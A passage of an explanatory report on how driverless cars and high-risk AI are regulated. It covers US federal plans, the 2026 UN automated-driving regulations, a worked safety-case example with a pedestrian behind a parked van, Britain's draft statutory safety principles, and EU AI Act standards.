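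But once a car no longer needs an exemption, NHTSA can no longer attach conditions to one. Unless something replaces those conditions, modernising the equipment standards will reduce federal control over how new driverless cars operate.

### Plans for a driving test

The replacement might be a set of "behavioral competencies", driving tasks that an automated system must be able to perform. NHTSA wants tests for them that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It also plans to choose measures that predict and track safety for each competency. Morrison aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

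Lawyers at Sidley doubt that this will happen. In July 2026 the work was at the "pre-rule" stage, when the agency asks for comments without proposing requirements. The eight rulemakings that are further along, including one on sun visors, adapt ten existing standards to cars without human drivers but do not create standards for automated driving.

Another of the eight suggests what an objective test could look like. The current standard for rear visibility uses test cylinders to check what a driver can see behind the car. For a car with no driver, NHTSA would set requirements for detecting the cylinders. Anyone can repeat such a test, but construction zones, police officers' hand signals and school buses vary much more than cylinders do. A manufacturer could also tune its software to a fixed course, so passing would not show how the car behaves in construction zones that the course doesn't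 include.

Guidance may come before binding rules. At a March 2026 event, Morrison said that forthcoming guidance would address minimum performance for driving competencies, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). NHTSA has also asked for comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving. It has withdrawn AV STEP, a programme for evaluating automated vehicles that the previous administration proposed in its last weeks.

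Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to prepare them but would also stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose safety cases meet the Act's requirements. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the bill's ban on state laws that prohibit the manufacture or sale of such vehicles "in whole or in part".

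Whether this would improve safety depends on who would check the safety case. If federal officials reviewed it carefully and could act on it quickly, companies would have one demanding standard for the whole country. If not, the Act would replace state controls with a document. States have used permits to take Cruise's cars off the road and Waymo's off California's freeways. Brooks (2026), testifying to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's expansion of federal authority.

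A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against the draft, although Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. The unofficial tracker Congress Docket showed no further progress by June.

A broader vehicle-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, did much better, passing the full committee 48 to 1. According to Consumer Reports (2026), it includes measures on misleading claims about automation, and its supporters meant it to become part of a large transportation bill. That larger bill was still in dispute on November 18, when Wilson (2026) reported on campaigns against it in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

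### What guidance did alone

Federal guidance gave companies and officials a shared vocabulary. The 2016 policy adopted SAE's levels of automation and introduced the idea of an operational design domain, which California now uses in its binding rules. The 12 subjects were also a useful checklist for careful developers.

The voluntary guidance was much less successful at getting companies to explain their safety work. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted a voluntary self-assessment to NHTSA, while 62 held the permit that California required for testing on its roads. The NTSB found that the 16 self-assessments varied widely in detail and topics covered, and attributed this to the voluntary system, the limited guidance and the lack of any federal evaluation.

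Some companies also restrained themselves, as Uber did when it stopped testing everywhere after the Tempe crash. But guidance never made a company in these cases stop before its cars had failed in public, or wait until an outsider was satisfied before resuming. The California DMV could impose both conditions on Waymo in November 2026 because Waymo needed a permit from the agency.

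## The United Nations regulation on automated driving of 2026

In the American cases, voluntary guidance never made a company wait for an outsider's approval. On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted requirements for automated driving systems that will make companies wait for such approval in many countries. The requirements take two legal forms. They cover SAE Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, the car drives itself in some situations, such as on a highway, but a person must take over in others.

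The forum also adopted roughly 90 amendments to older regulations so that those rules still make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

The new rules contain few pass marks. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reports an explanation given in March by Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. The representative said the rules rely less on strict tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars on the road. Engineers had developed most of these methods for voluntary use, and the forum has now turned them into legal duties.

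### Two instruments with different dates

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals. A manufacturer applies to one country's authority for type approval, the approval a vehicle design needs before sale. Other countries that apply the regulation then recognise the approval, so the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in each one.

The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, 2026, governments have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around January 30, 2027. It will not bind a government that objects, and a government that accepts it can postpone applying it.

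Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the members established it at their June 2026 session. It imposes no duty on a manufacturer until a country brings it into national law, so there is no single date on which it begins to bind manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start bringing the regulation into national law, and may adopt all or part of the text. A member that concludes it can't adopt the regulation must tell the forum why in writing.

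News reports confused the two instruments. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the start date for the rules in general, but that date applies only to Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which matches neither instrument's date.

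Countries can use the global regulation with either type approval or American-style self-certification. The United States endorsed it, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but NHTSA is still working on voluntary guidance on the same subjects. On July 31, the agency opened a year-long comment period on an update that may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and work zones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

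### What the manufacturer must do and the authority must check

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning its own arrangements for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the driving system. These include a safety policy, a clear division of responsibility and staff training, and the regulation requires an audit of them. Uber lacked such arrangements before the Tempe crash, and an auditor would quickly have found this.

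An audit can confirm that a procedure exists without showing that it works. In July 2026, the group writing guidance on the regulation discussed a proposal to stop expecting companies to actively develop staff competence through structured training. The new text would focus on whether companies have and maintain training plans. Another proposal would remove the word "effective" from "effective communication channels", GlobalAutoRegs reports. An authority that followed such wording could approve a company that had training plans but did little training.

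The second duty is to write a safety case. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation, describes it as claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Under the voluntary standard UL 4600, a company can keep its safety case from outsiders, but a company seeking type approval under Regulation No. 185 must use it to persuade an authority.

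Third, the manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times with small changes. Track tests show whether the real brakes and sensors behave as they did in simulation, and driving on public roads can reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate.

Because so much of the evidence comes from simulation, the authority has to judge the simulator as well as the car. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft of the global regulation under which authorities would evaluate whether the test environments and evidence were suitable. They could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if they were not convinced. Under type approval they can also refuse to approve the vehicle.

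After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their performance. The group drafting the guidance discussed an example in which a car fails to reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes. A car that stops as planned might still cause a collision because of where it stopped. The group left some of those situations for its next phase of work.

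Waiting for collisions to show that a car is dangerous is slow and harmful, so the European Commission has presented research on earlier warning signs. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If someone picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, this measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. The measure is useful, but crashes are so rare that most of its alarms would still be false.

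Finally, each vehicle must carry a data recorder. Under recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it would log when someone switches the system on or off, when the car leaves its operational design domain, and when it falls back to a safer state. It would also store more detailed data on the vehicle's movement and sensors around a collision. Investigators could then establish whether a person or the system was driving without relying on the company's account. They would still need access to the data, which was the difficulty when Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash reports.

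The regulation does not always explain how to check compliance with these duties. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest, simplify it or remove it. Until this is resolved, an authority may know what a manufacturer must achieve but not what to examine.

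### A safety case for a pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a driverless car is going down a street when a pedestrian steps out from in front of a tall parked van, which had hidden her from the car's sensors. The manufacturer has to argue that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk to her. The figures below are invented.

The simplest claim would be that the car never hits anyone in this situation. To be certain of that, the car must have stopped by the time she reaches its path:

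response time + (car's speed ÷ braking) ≤ gap between van and car ÷ pedestrian's speed

Suppose the car leaves a gap of 2 metres when it passes the van, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses the gap in 1.43 seconds, which leaves 0.93 seconds for braking. In that time the car can slow by 5.6 m/s, or 20 km/h, so if it passes the van at 20 km/h, it can stop by the time the pedestrian has crossed the gap.

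A child running at 3 m/s crosses the gap in 0.67 seconds. That leaves 0.17 seconds for braking, so the car would have to pass the van at under 4 km/h. The table gives the highest speed at which the front of the car could hit the pedestrian if she steps out at the worst moment.

| Pedestrian's speed | Car passing at 20 km/h | At 30 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | Car stops in time | 10 km/h | 20 km/h |
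| 1.8 m/s (walking fast) | 7 km/h | 17 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 3 m/s (running) | 16 km/h | 26 km/h | 36 km/h |

A taxi that crawled past every parked van would be useless, so the manufacturer needs a weaker claim. It might claim that the car passes such vans at no more than 20 km/h, stops for anyone walking at an ordinary pace, and hits a running child only rarely and at no more than 16 km/h. It would also claim that a competent and careful driver would do no better. The manufacturer needs evidence for each of these claims, and an assessor can challenge any of them.

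| Step in the argument | Evidence | Where an assessor could attack |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises vehicles that could hide someone | Road recordings in which people have marked every such vehicle | The recordings may contain few lorries or vans with open doors |
| It slows to 20 km/h and leaves 2 metres | Speed and position logs from road tests | Oncoming traffic may leave room for only 1 metre, and the car could then hit a walker at 15 km/h |
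| It responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² | Track tests with a moving dummy | On a wet road it may brake at only 4 m/s² and hit a walker at 7 km/h |
| Collisions with runners are rare | Simulation of many encounters | The simulated pedestrians may behave like adults at crossings, not children at play |
| A competent and careful driver would do no better | Comparison with a model of a human driver | The manufacturer may have chosen a slow or inattentive driver for the model |

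The response time of 0.5 seconds is especially open to doubt. In Tempe, Uber's system detected the woman early but kept changing its classification of her. If this car took 0.8 seconds to respond, it could hit the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. Track tests might miss such a delay if they all used the same easily recognised dummy.

Test driving on public roads can't settle the matter either. Suppose the company's test cars pass 100,000 parked vans without hitting anyone. A standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 collisions per 100,000 vans. At that rate, a fleet that passes a million vans a day could still hit up to about 30 people daily. The manufacturer therefore has to rely heavily on simulation. The assessor's best response may be to choose a few simulated encounters, ask for them to be repeated on a track, and compare where the car stops with where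 it stopped in the simulation.

The safety case also has to cover conditions outside those the car was designed for. The University of York's published method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe includes showing that the system recognises the limits of its operating conditions and has a low-risk strategy beyond them. For example, the manufacturer must show that this car would notice if heavy rain weakened its brakes too much, and would then slow down further or stop driving.

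Some newer designs make the first step in the argument much harder to examine. In an "end-to-end" system, one AI model performs the whole driving task, so there may be no separate part that identifies vans and no written rule about slowing beside them. Japan warned in October 2026 that the decisions of such systems are hard to understand and that accidents are difficult to trace to a cause. The assessor can still observe what the car does, but has less reason to expect the same behaviour on another street.

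Even a perfect safety case does not settle how often a car is allowed to hit a running child at 16 km/h. In type approval, a public authority must decide this. That removes one objection to voluntary rules, which is that they let the manufacturer decide how much danger other people must accept. But the authority decides for one design at a time, and the manufacturer has selected most of the evidence.

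### Why the regulation has few pass marks

As the Department for Transport notes, the regulation requires a driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a standard that Britain also uses in its own law. A general duty like this covers situations that test designers have not foreseen. A car that drives at 20 km/h regardless of the gap would pass a fixed test with a walking adult and a 2-metre gap. The same car could hit someone on a narrower street, even though the manufacturer had met every requirement of the test.

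A prescriptive rule is easier to write for a narrow task. The older UN regulation on automated lane keeping could set a braking threshold for emergencies because it dealt with one function. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) and its partners advised Britain's transport department against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles, arguing that the technology was changing quickly and that engineers had no standard method of demonstrating its safety. They proposed a safety case instead, so that manufacturers could use different methods. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run American motor vehicle agencies, also preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

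These are good reasons for a general duty, but letting the manufacturer write the argument is still risky, because the manufacturer decides which hazards to discuss, which simulations to run and how to describe the results. An authority can demand more tests, but it first has to notice what is missing. It could have less access to information if it approved a driving system separately from the vehicle, an option the United Kingdom has examined. The UK paper noted that separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but that a supplier might withhold information and legal responsibility might become unclear.

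Authorities may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One might accept a 16 km/h impact with a running child, while another allows no more than 10 km/h. Because countries recognise each other's approvals under Regulation No. 185, the more lenient decision could put the car on roads in both countries.

A country that receives the car may lack the expertise to repeat the assessment. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom explained that they applied only to authorities granting one. This division is sensible if the purpose is to avoid duplicate work, but it makes every participating country dependent on the quality of the others' assessments. The drafters have listed the mutual recognition provisions for later review, according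 to another GlobalAutoRegs (2026) page.

### What the guidance document can fix

The forum's main remedy for inconsistent decisions is a guidance and interpretation document. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it should help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. Authorities can already work from drafts. At a meeting in Brussels in July, the drafters dealt with nearly 60 change requests.

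The guidance explains the requirements without introducing new obligations. It can give examples of good evidence and make it harder for a manufacturer to claim that it misunderstood a duty. It helps much less in deciding how safe a system must be. The proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept of a "competent and careful" driver. It allows several approaches and presumes none to be better, so two authorities could follow it and still disagree about the running child.

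Some of the differences need changes to the regulation itself. In September, three months after the forum adopted the text, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group warned that readers could misread one provision as requiring a car to begin handing over control whenever the user asks, even if the user isn't ready to drive. They also proposed a stricter definition of a "suitably engaged" user, who would have to be physically able to reach the controls and have responded properly to the handover. Both points concern basic questions about who is driving.

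A new workshop on implementation held its first meeting on October 15, 2026, and will run until November 2028. A second phase of drafting begins in The Hague on December 7, with proposals due by January 2029. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. That seems right, because an authority that approves a car in the first two years will be applying a rule whose drafters are still working out parts of its meaning.

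### China's mandatory standard and its test scenarios

China followed the UN vote with a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems in August 2026. Mandatory standards are binding under Chinese law, unlike the voluntary technical standards of ISO or IEEE. China had helped lead the drafting of the global regulation and based its standard on that text.

The standard was still awaiting approval in June, when China's industry ministry described its contents. According to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), it covers all the core technical content of the global regulation and adds more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, with a separate minimum level of safety for each. It also strengthens the rules on training and informing users to prevent misuse.

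The biggest difference is in testing. China keeps the combination of simulation, track and road tests but adds standardised test scenarios. In the example of the parked van, a standard scenario could fix the van's position, the gap and the dummy's speed, so that every manufacturer faced the same situation. An assessor could then compare two cars directly, and a company could not leave the hazard out of its evidence.

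Even when the scenario is fixed, someone must decide whether the car has to avoid the dummy altogether to pass, or may hit it below a certain speed. The ministry's description did not give such limits.

Adding standard scenarios would make the UN approach more consistent while keeping its general duty. The scenarios would identify cars that fail at basic tasks, and the safety case would still have to cover everything else. But a company could tune its car to stop for a dummy that walks out at 1.4 m/s without making sure it stops for a child who runs, so China's authorities will still have to examine evidence from outside the standard scenarios.

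## Britain's statutory safety principles for self-driving vehicles

Even with type approval under the UN regulation, a self-driving car will need the transport minister's authorisation before it can go on British roads. The minister must first consider a short statement of safety principles. The draft published in June 2026 has ten principles, each a sentence long with a brief explanation. Most of them could appear in a voluntary code, but the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives them legal weight.

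### What "particular regard" obliges

Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test", which requires that it can travel safely and legally with nobody watching the road. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle is safe.

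The Act doesn't define "particular regard". On an ordinary reading, the minister must give the principles extra weight but may depart from them for a good reason. Authorising a robotaxi without considering the statement would be unlawful, and a court could overturn the decision. If the minister considered the statement and decided that a car's weakness on snow mattered little in Cornwall, the decision would probably stand, because courts reviewing such decisions mostly look at how the minister reached them.

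The duty falls on the minister, so a company doesn't commit an offence merely because its car violates the fifth principle by behaving unpredictably. A company whose car follows all ten principles still has no right to authorisation. It must also meet other requirements, including rules meant to ensure that it is competent, reputable and financially sound.

The minister must also monitor the authorised vehicles and publish a yearly report on how far their performance is consistent with the principles. A bad report has no automatic consequence, but it could be evidence that a vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test, which is a ground for withdrawing its authorisation.

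The Act also bars the minister from authorising any vehicle until a statement is in effect. The first statement needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so the government can update the text fairly quickly.

### Penalties for companies

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. The government can also require operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board to hold a licence. These companies face most of the Act's sanctions.

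| Failure | What can follow |
|---|---|
| The car commits a traffic infraction, breaches an authorisation requirement or no longer passes the test | The minister can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
| The minister suspects one of these failures and proposes to investigate | Immediate suspension during the inquiry |
| The car commits an infraction, or the company breaches a regulatory requirement | An order to fix the problem, an order to compensate road users, or a fine that may depend on turnover |
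| The company gives false safety information or withholds what it must provide | Prosecution under section 24 of the Act, with up to two years in prison |
| Somebody then dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned of | Prosecution, with up to 14 years in prison |

The Act makes individuals liable as well as the company, and individuals can go to prison. They include the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, and any senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence. The company and the nominated person have a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. Investigators can demand documents, require staff to attend interviews and, with a warrant, search the premises.

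The heaviest penalties therefore concern what the company told the government. If a company's tests show that its car often fails to detect wheelchair users, the company omits those results from its application, and the car later kills a wheelchair user, the people responsible could face up to 14 years in prison. This offence would not apply if the company had disclosed the results and the minister had authorised the car anyway. The possible prison sentence is a much harsher penalty than the $1.5 million that Cruise paid for its incomplete crash reports, and it gives companies a strong reason to include bad results in their safety cases.

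The principles matter less for these sanctions than for authorisation. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood informed Parliament in writing that the minister "may" take them into account when deciding whether an incident needs investigating and how severe a sanction should be.

### The ten draft principles

The Department for Transport proposes that self-driving vehicles should:

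1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
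9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate.

The last principle also covers evidence. A company that compares its car with human drivers should use data from comparable places, and the humans should resemble British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This addresses a problem raised in the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), which found that operators' safety claims rest on American studies and cautioned that the results might not carry over to London's streets.

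The first principle is harder to check than it looks because the Highway Code mixes legal requirements with advice. For example, it advises drivers to leave at least a two-second gap on faster roads, which is 40 metres at 72 km/h. Mobileye's formula gave a gap of 24 metres at the same speed for a car that responds in half a second and brakes well. A car that kept 24 metres would be ignoring the Code's advice, although its manufacturer could argue that the two-second gap was meant to allow for slower human reactions. The draft gives the minister no basis for choosing between the two gaps, and two companies could reasonably read the principle differently.

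The eighth principle can conflict with the first. Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting at a red light, and a paramedic beckons it forward to let an ambulance out. Under the draft, the car should respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, but it should also obey the light. A human driver would probably check both ways and creep over the line.

The company has a good reason to make its car wait at a red light, even with an ambulance behind it. Under the Act, a car commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver, so crossing the light could lead to a suspension or a fine, while waiting lawfully probably could not. The word "safely" doesn't make clear whether the car should move, because waiting is safe for the taxi's passengers but the delay may be dangerous for the patient in the ambulance.

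The ten principles have no order of priority, unlike Asimov's Laws, which were ranked. If two principles conflicted, the minister would have to settle which prevailed through conditions on each authorisation or more detailed guidance. Such conflicts are plausible, since the London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence of disjointed interactions between driverless cars and emergency crews.

### The "careful and competent" driver

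The Act requires the government to frame the principles so that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The standard grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform. They considered three possibilities:

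- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver.

A fleet can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a fleet halves deaths by eliminating drunk driving, texting and speeding, but its cars occasionally hit a cyclist whom any attentive person would have seen. The fleet is safer than the average driver overall, but less safe than a careful one in those moments. Under the second standard, only crashes that are the car's fault would count against it, so a car could meet the standard without doing much to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

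Everyone who replied to the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, including which standard was strictest. The Urban Transport Group wanted the careful driver standard as the short-term minimum and "safer than average" as the long-term goal. The government considers the careful driver standard stricter, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers.

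When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% did not. According to the UK government, none of the opponents thought it was too strict, and people on both sides asked what it meant in practice.

The current government asked about the standard again in 2025 and received 80 responses, which the Department for Transport has summarised. Some respondents thought the standard reasonable. Others argued that it was too low for machines that don't get tired, and that it implied accepting the present number of deaths. A few pointed out that even court decisions on careless and dangerous driving set no absolute standard. Several industry respondents wanted Britain to rely on the UN regulation and its safety cases instead of comparing self-driving cars with human drivers.

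The criticism that the standard is too low has some merit. Some respondents wanted self-driving cars to react faster than 1.6 seconds, which they said courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver to notice a hazard and react. In the earlier example, the pedestrian who stepped out from in front of a parked van reached the car's path in 1.43 seconds. A human driver who took 1.6 seconds to react would hit her before braking, while a car that responded in 0.5 seconds could stop in time from 20 km/h. If "careful and competent" means human reaction times, a machine could meet the standard while hitting someone it could have avoided. The standard is considerably higher if it also means leaving more room beside parked vans. The draft calls for proactive responses to hazards, which suggests the second reading, but it doesn't specify how much room is enough.

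The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way. It also expects that adding to the UN requirements would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The argument about delay is serious if the first cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars are safer, at least on American streets.

### Why the draft has behaviours instead of numbers

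Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided to judge behaviour instead. People in its public workshops described good driving as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom in terms of crash rates. British driving examiners and vehicle approval officials have already adapted the learner driver assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch authority is considering comparing automated vehicles with drivers good enough to start training as examiners.

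An assessor can watch whether a car slows near a school, so the minister can check its behaviour before it goes on sale. The department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. That is plausible but unproven. A learner who drives well for 40 minutes has shown general abilities that will probably carry over to other streets, but a machine might pass the same test and still misread one unusual junction. Every car with the same software would then make the same mistake there.

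The department's main objection to a number is the amount of driving needed to test it. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone. If its true rate were *r* deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet beats a given rate, that probability can be no more than 5%:

e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20) ÷ *r*, or about 3 ÷ *r*

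To prove that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate, the fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death. British roads are safer, with roughly 1,600 deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 0.48 per 100 million miles. Against that rate, the fleet would need about 620 million miles without a death, which would take a thousand taxis more than 12 years if each covered 50,000 miles a year. A single death, even one that the car could not have prevented, would raise the required distance to about 980 million miles.

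Many good fleets would fail this test. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human average would have only a 9% chance of driving 620 million miles without a death.

These figures also use the average driver instead of the careful and competent one. If careful drivers cause deaths at half the average rate (an invented figure, since official statistics don't identify careful drivers), the required distance doubles to about 1.24 billion miles. The average also combines motorways with city streets, so a London taxi fleet would need a separate benchmark.

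### What injuries and simulation can add

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. The figures below are rounded from recent British totals and use the same formula.

| Outcome | People per year | Per 100 million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 1,600 | 0.48 | 620 million |
| Killed or seriously injured | 30,000 | 9 | 33 million |
| All reported casualties | 130,000 | 39 | 8 million |

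The formula treats each casualty as a separate event, although one crash can injure several people, so the true requirements are somewhat higher. A large fleet will also have some injuries because other drivers will run into it, but it can still show that it is safer than average drivers. Over 100 million miles, average drivers would produce about nine deaths or serious injuries. A fleet that was only as safe as they are would have about a 2% chance of producing three or fewer.

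Minor crashes provide evidence faster, but they are less closely connected to deaths. A self-driving car may have far fewer minor crashes than a human driver and still fail in a rare situation where the failure is fatal. Minor crashes are also harder to compare, because a company can record every scrape while people often don't report theirs. The department has also found problems in some police forces' collision data.

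Near misses are more frequent still, and many respondents to the 2025 exercise wanted companies to report them. Several industry respondents objected that such data was neither useful nor practical, and another respondent noted that there are usually no equivalent figures for human drivers. Near-miss data can still give useful warning, before somebody dies, that a fleet is getting worse or keeps braking late for motorcyclists, but without a human baseline it can't show that the fleet is safer than careful human drivers.

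Simulation helps most with known dangers. Suppose a taxi meets a pedestrian stepping out from in front of a van once in 100,000 miles. Ten thousand simulated encounters then represent a billion miles of exposure to that danger. If the taxi hits nobody, the same formula gives 95% confidence that it would cause fewer than 0.3 such collisions per 100 million miles. The result holds only if the simulated sensors and pedestrians are realistic, and it covers only that danger. Engineers can also replay fatal crashes caused by people to see whether the taxi avoids them, but this won't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

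The arithmetic supports the department's refusal to make a death rate the test for authorisation. It is a weaker argument against using numbers afterwards, because a national fleet could produce enough injury data for a meaningful comparison within a few years. Some respondents proposed checks on engineering and testing before launch, followed by comparisons with human drivers. The draft sets no numerical target for the yearly report, so the minister will have to decide each time whether a fleet's results are good enough.

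### Consultation and timetable

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The government had not published the outcome by early December.

Some industry groups want more precision. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from an association of transport technology companies, supports the draft as a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The motorcycle industry's submission, described in MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, asks for enforceable technical requirements and ongoing testing, because the technology still struggles to detect motorcycles consistently. Companies usually have little reason to ask for stricter rules, but manufacturers can't tell from a vague principle what evidence the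 minister will accept. Motorcyclists also can't use it to predict what the car will do.

Lightwood told Parliament that the government would lay the final statement before both Houses in 2027, depending on the outcome of the consultation. The Department for Transport expects the wider regulatory framework to be in place in the second half of that year. If the minister authorises the first vehicle then, the first yearly report can't appear before the second half of 2028.

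A separate permit scheme for passenger services could allow driverless taxis to carry passengers before Parliament votes on the principles. In October 2026, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that companies were testing in London, aiming to carry passengers by the end of the year. The government issues the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not given a date.

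## Technical standards under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union gives certain standards a stronger effect than Britain gives its safety principles, which a minister weighs before deciding. If a company's AI system meets one of these standards, the authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

Private bodies write the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The standards fell so far behind schedule that the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements in July 2026.

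The requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. For example, an AI agent sold by a company to read job applications, reject most applicants and invite the rest to interviews, without a recruiter approving each decision, is high-risk because hiring is on the list.

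### From a legal requirement to a standard

The law and the standard come from different institutions, in five steps:

1. The AI Act states a requirement. The hiring agent, for example, must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the Act gives no figure.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks recognised standards bodies for a standard. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, and the request now covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
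3. CEN and CENELEC write the standard. They are private associations whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, brings together experts from industry, universities and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
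5. A provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts its name on it, can then follow the standard and gain a presumption of conformity.

Without the citation in the fourth step, a European standard has no more legal force than the IEEE and UL standards for driverless cars.

The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an authority suspects that the hiring agent was trained on poor data and rejects too many older applicants. If the provider followed a cited standard on data quality, the authority has to show that the agent still breaches the Act. If the provider did not follow one, it has to justify its own method.

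### Ignoring a standard, or following it and causing harm

Providers are not legally required to follow harmonised standards. They can use another standard or their own method, as long as the result meets the Act's requirements. They can also use "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission writes itself.

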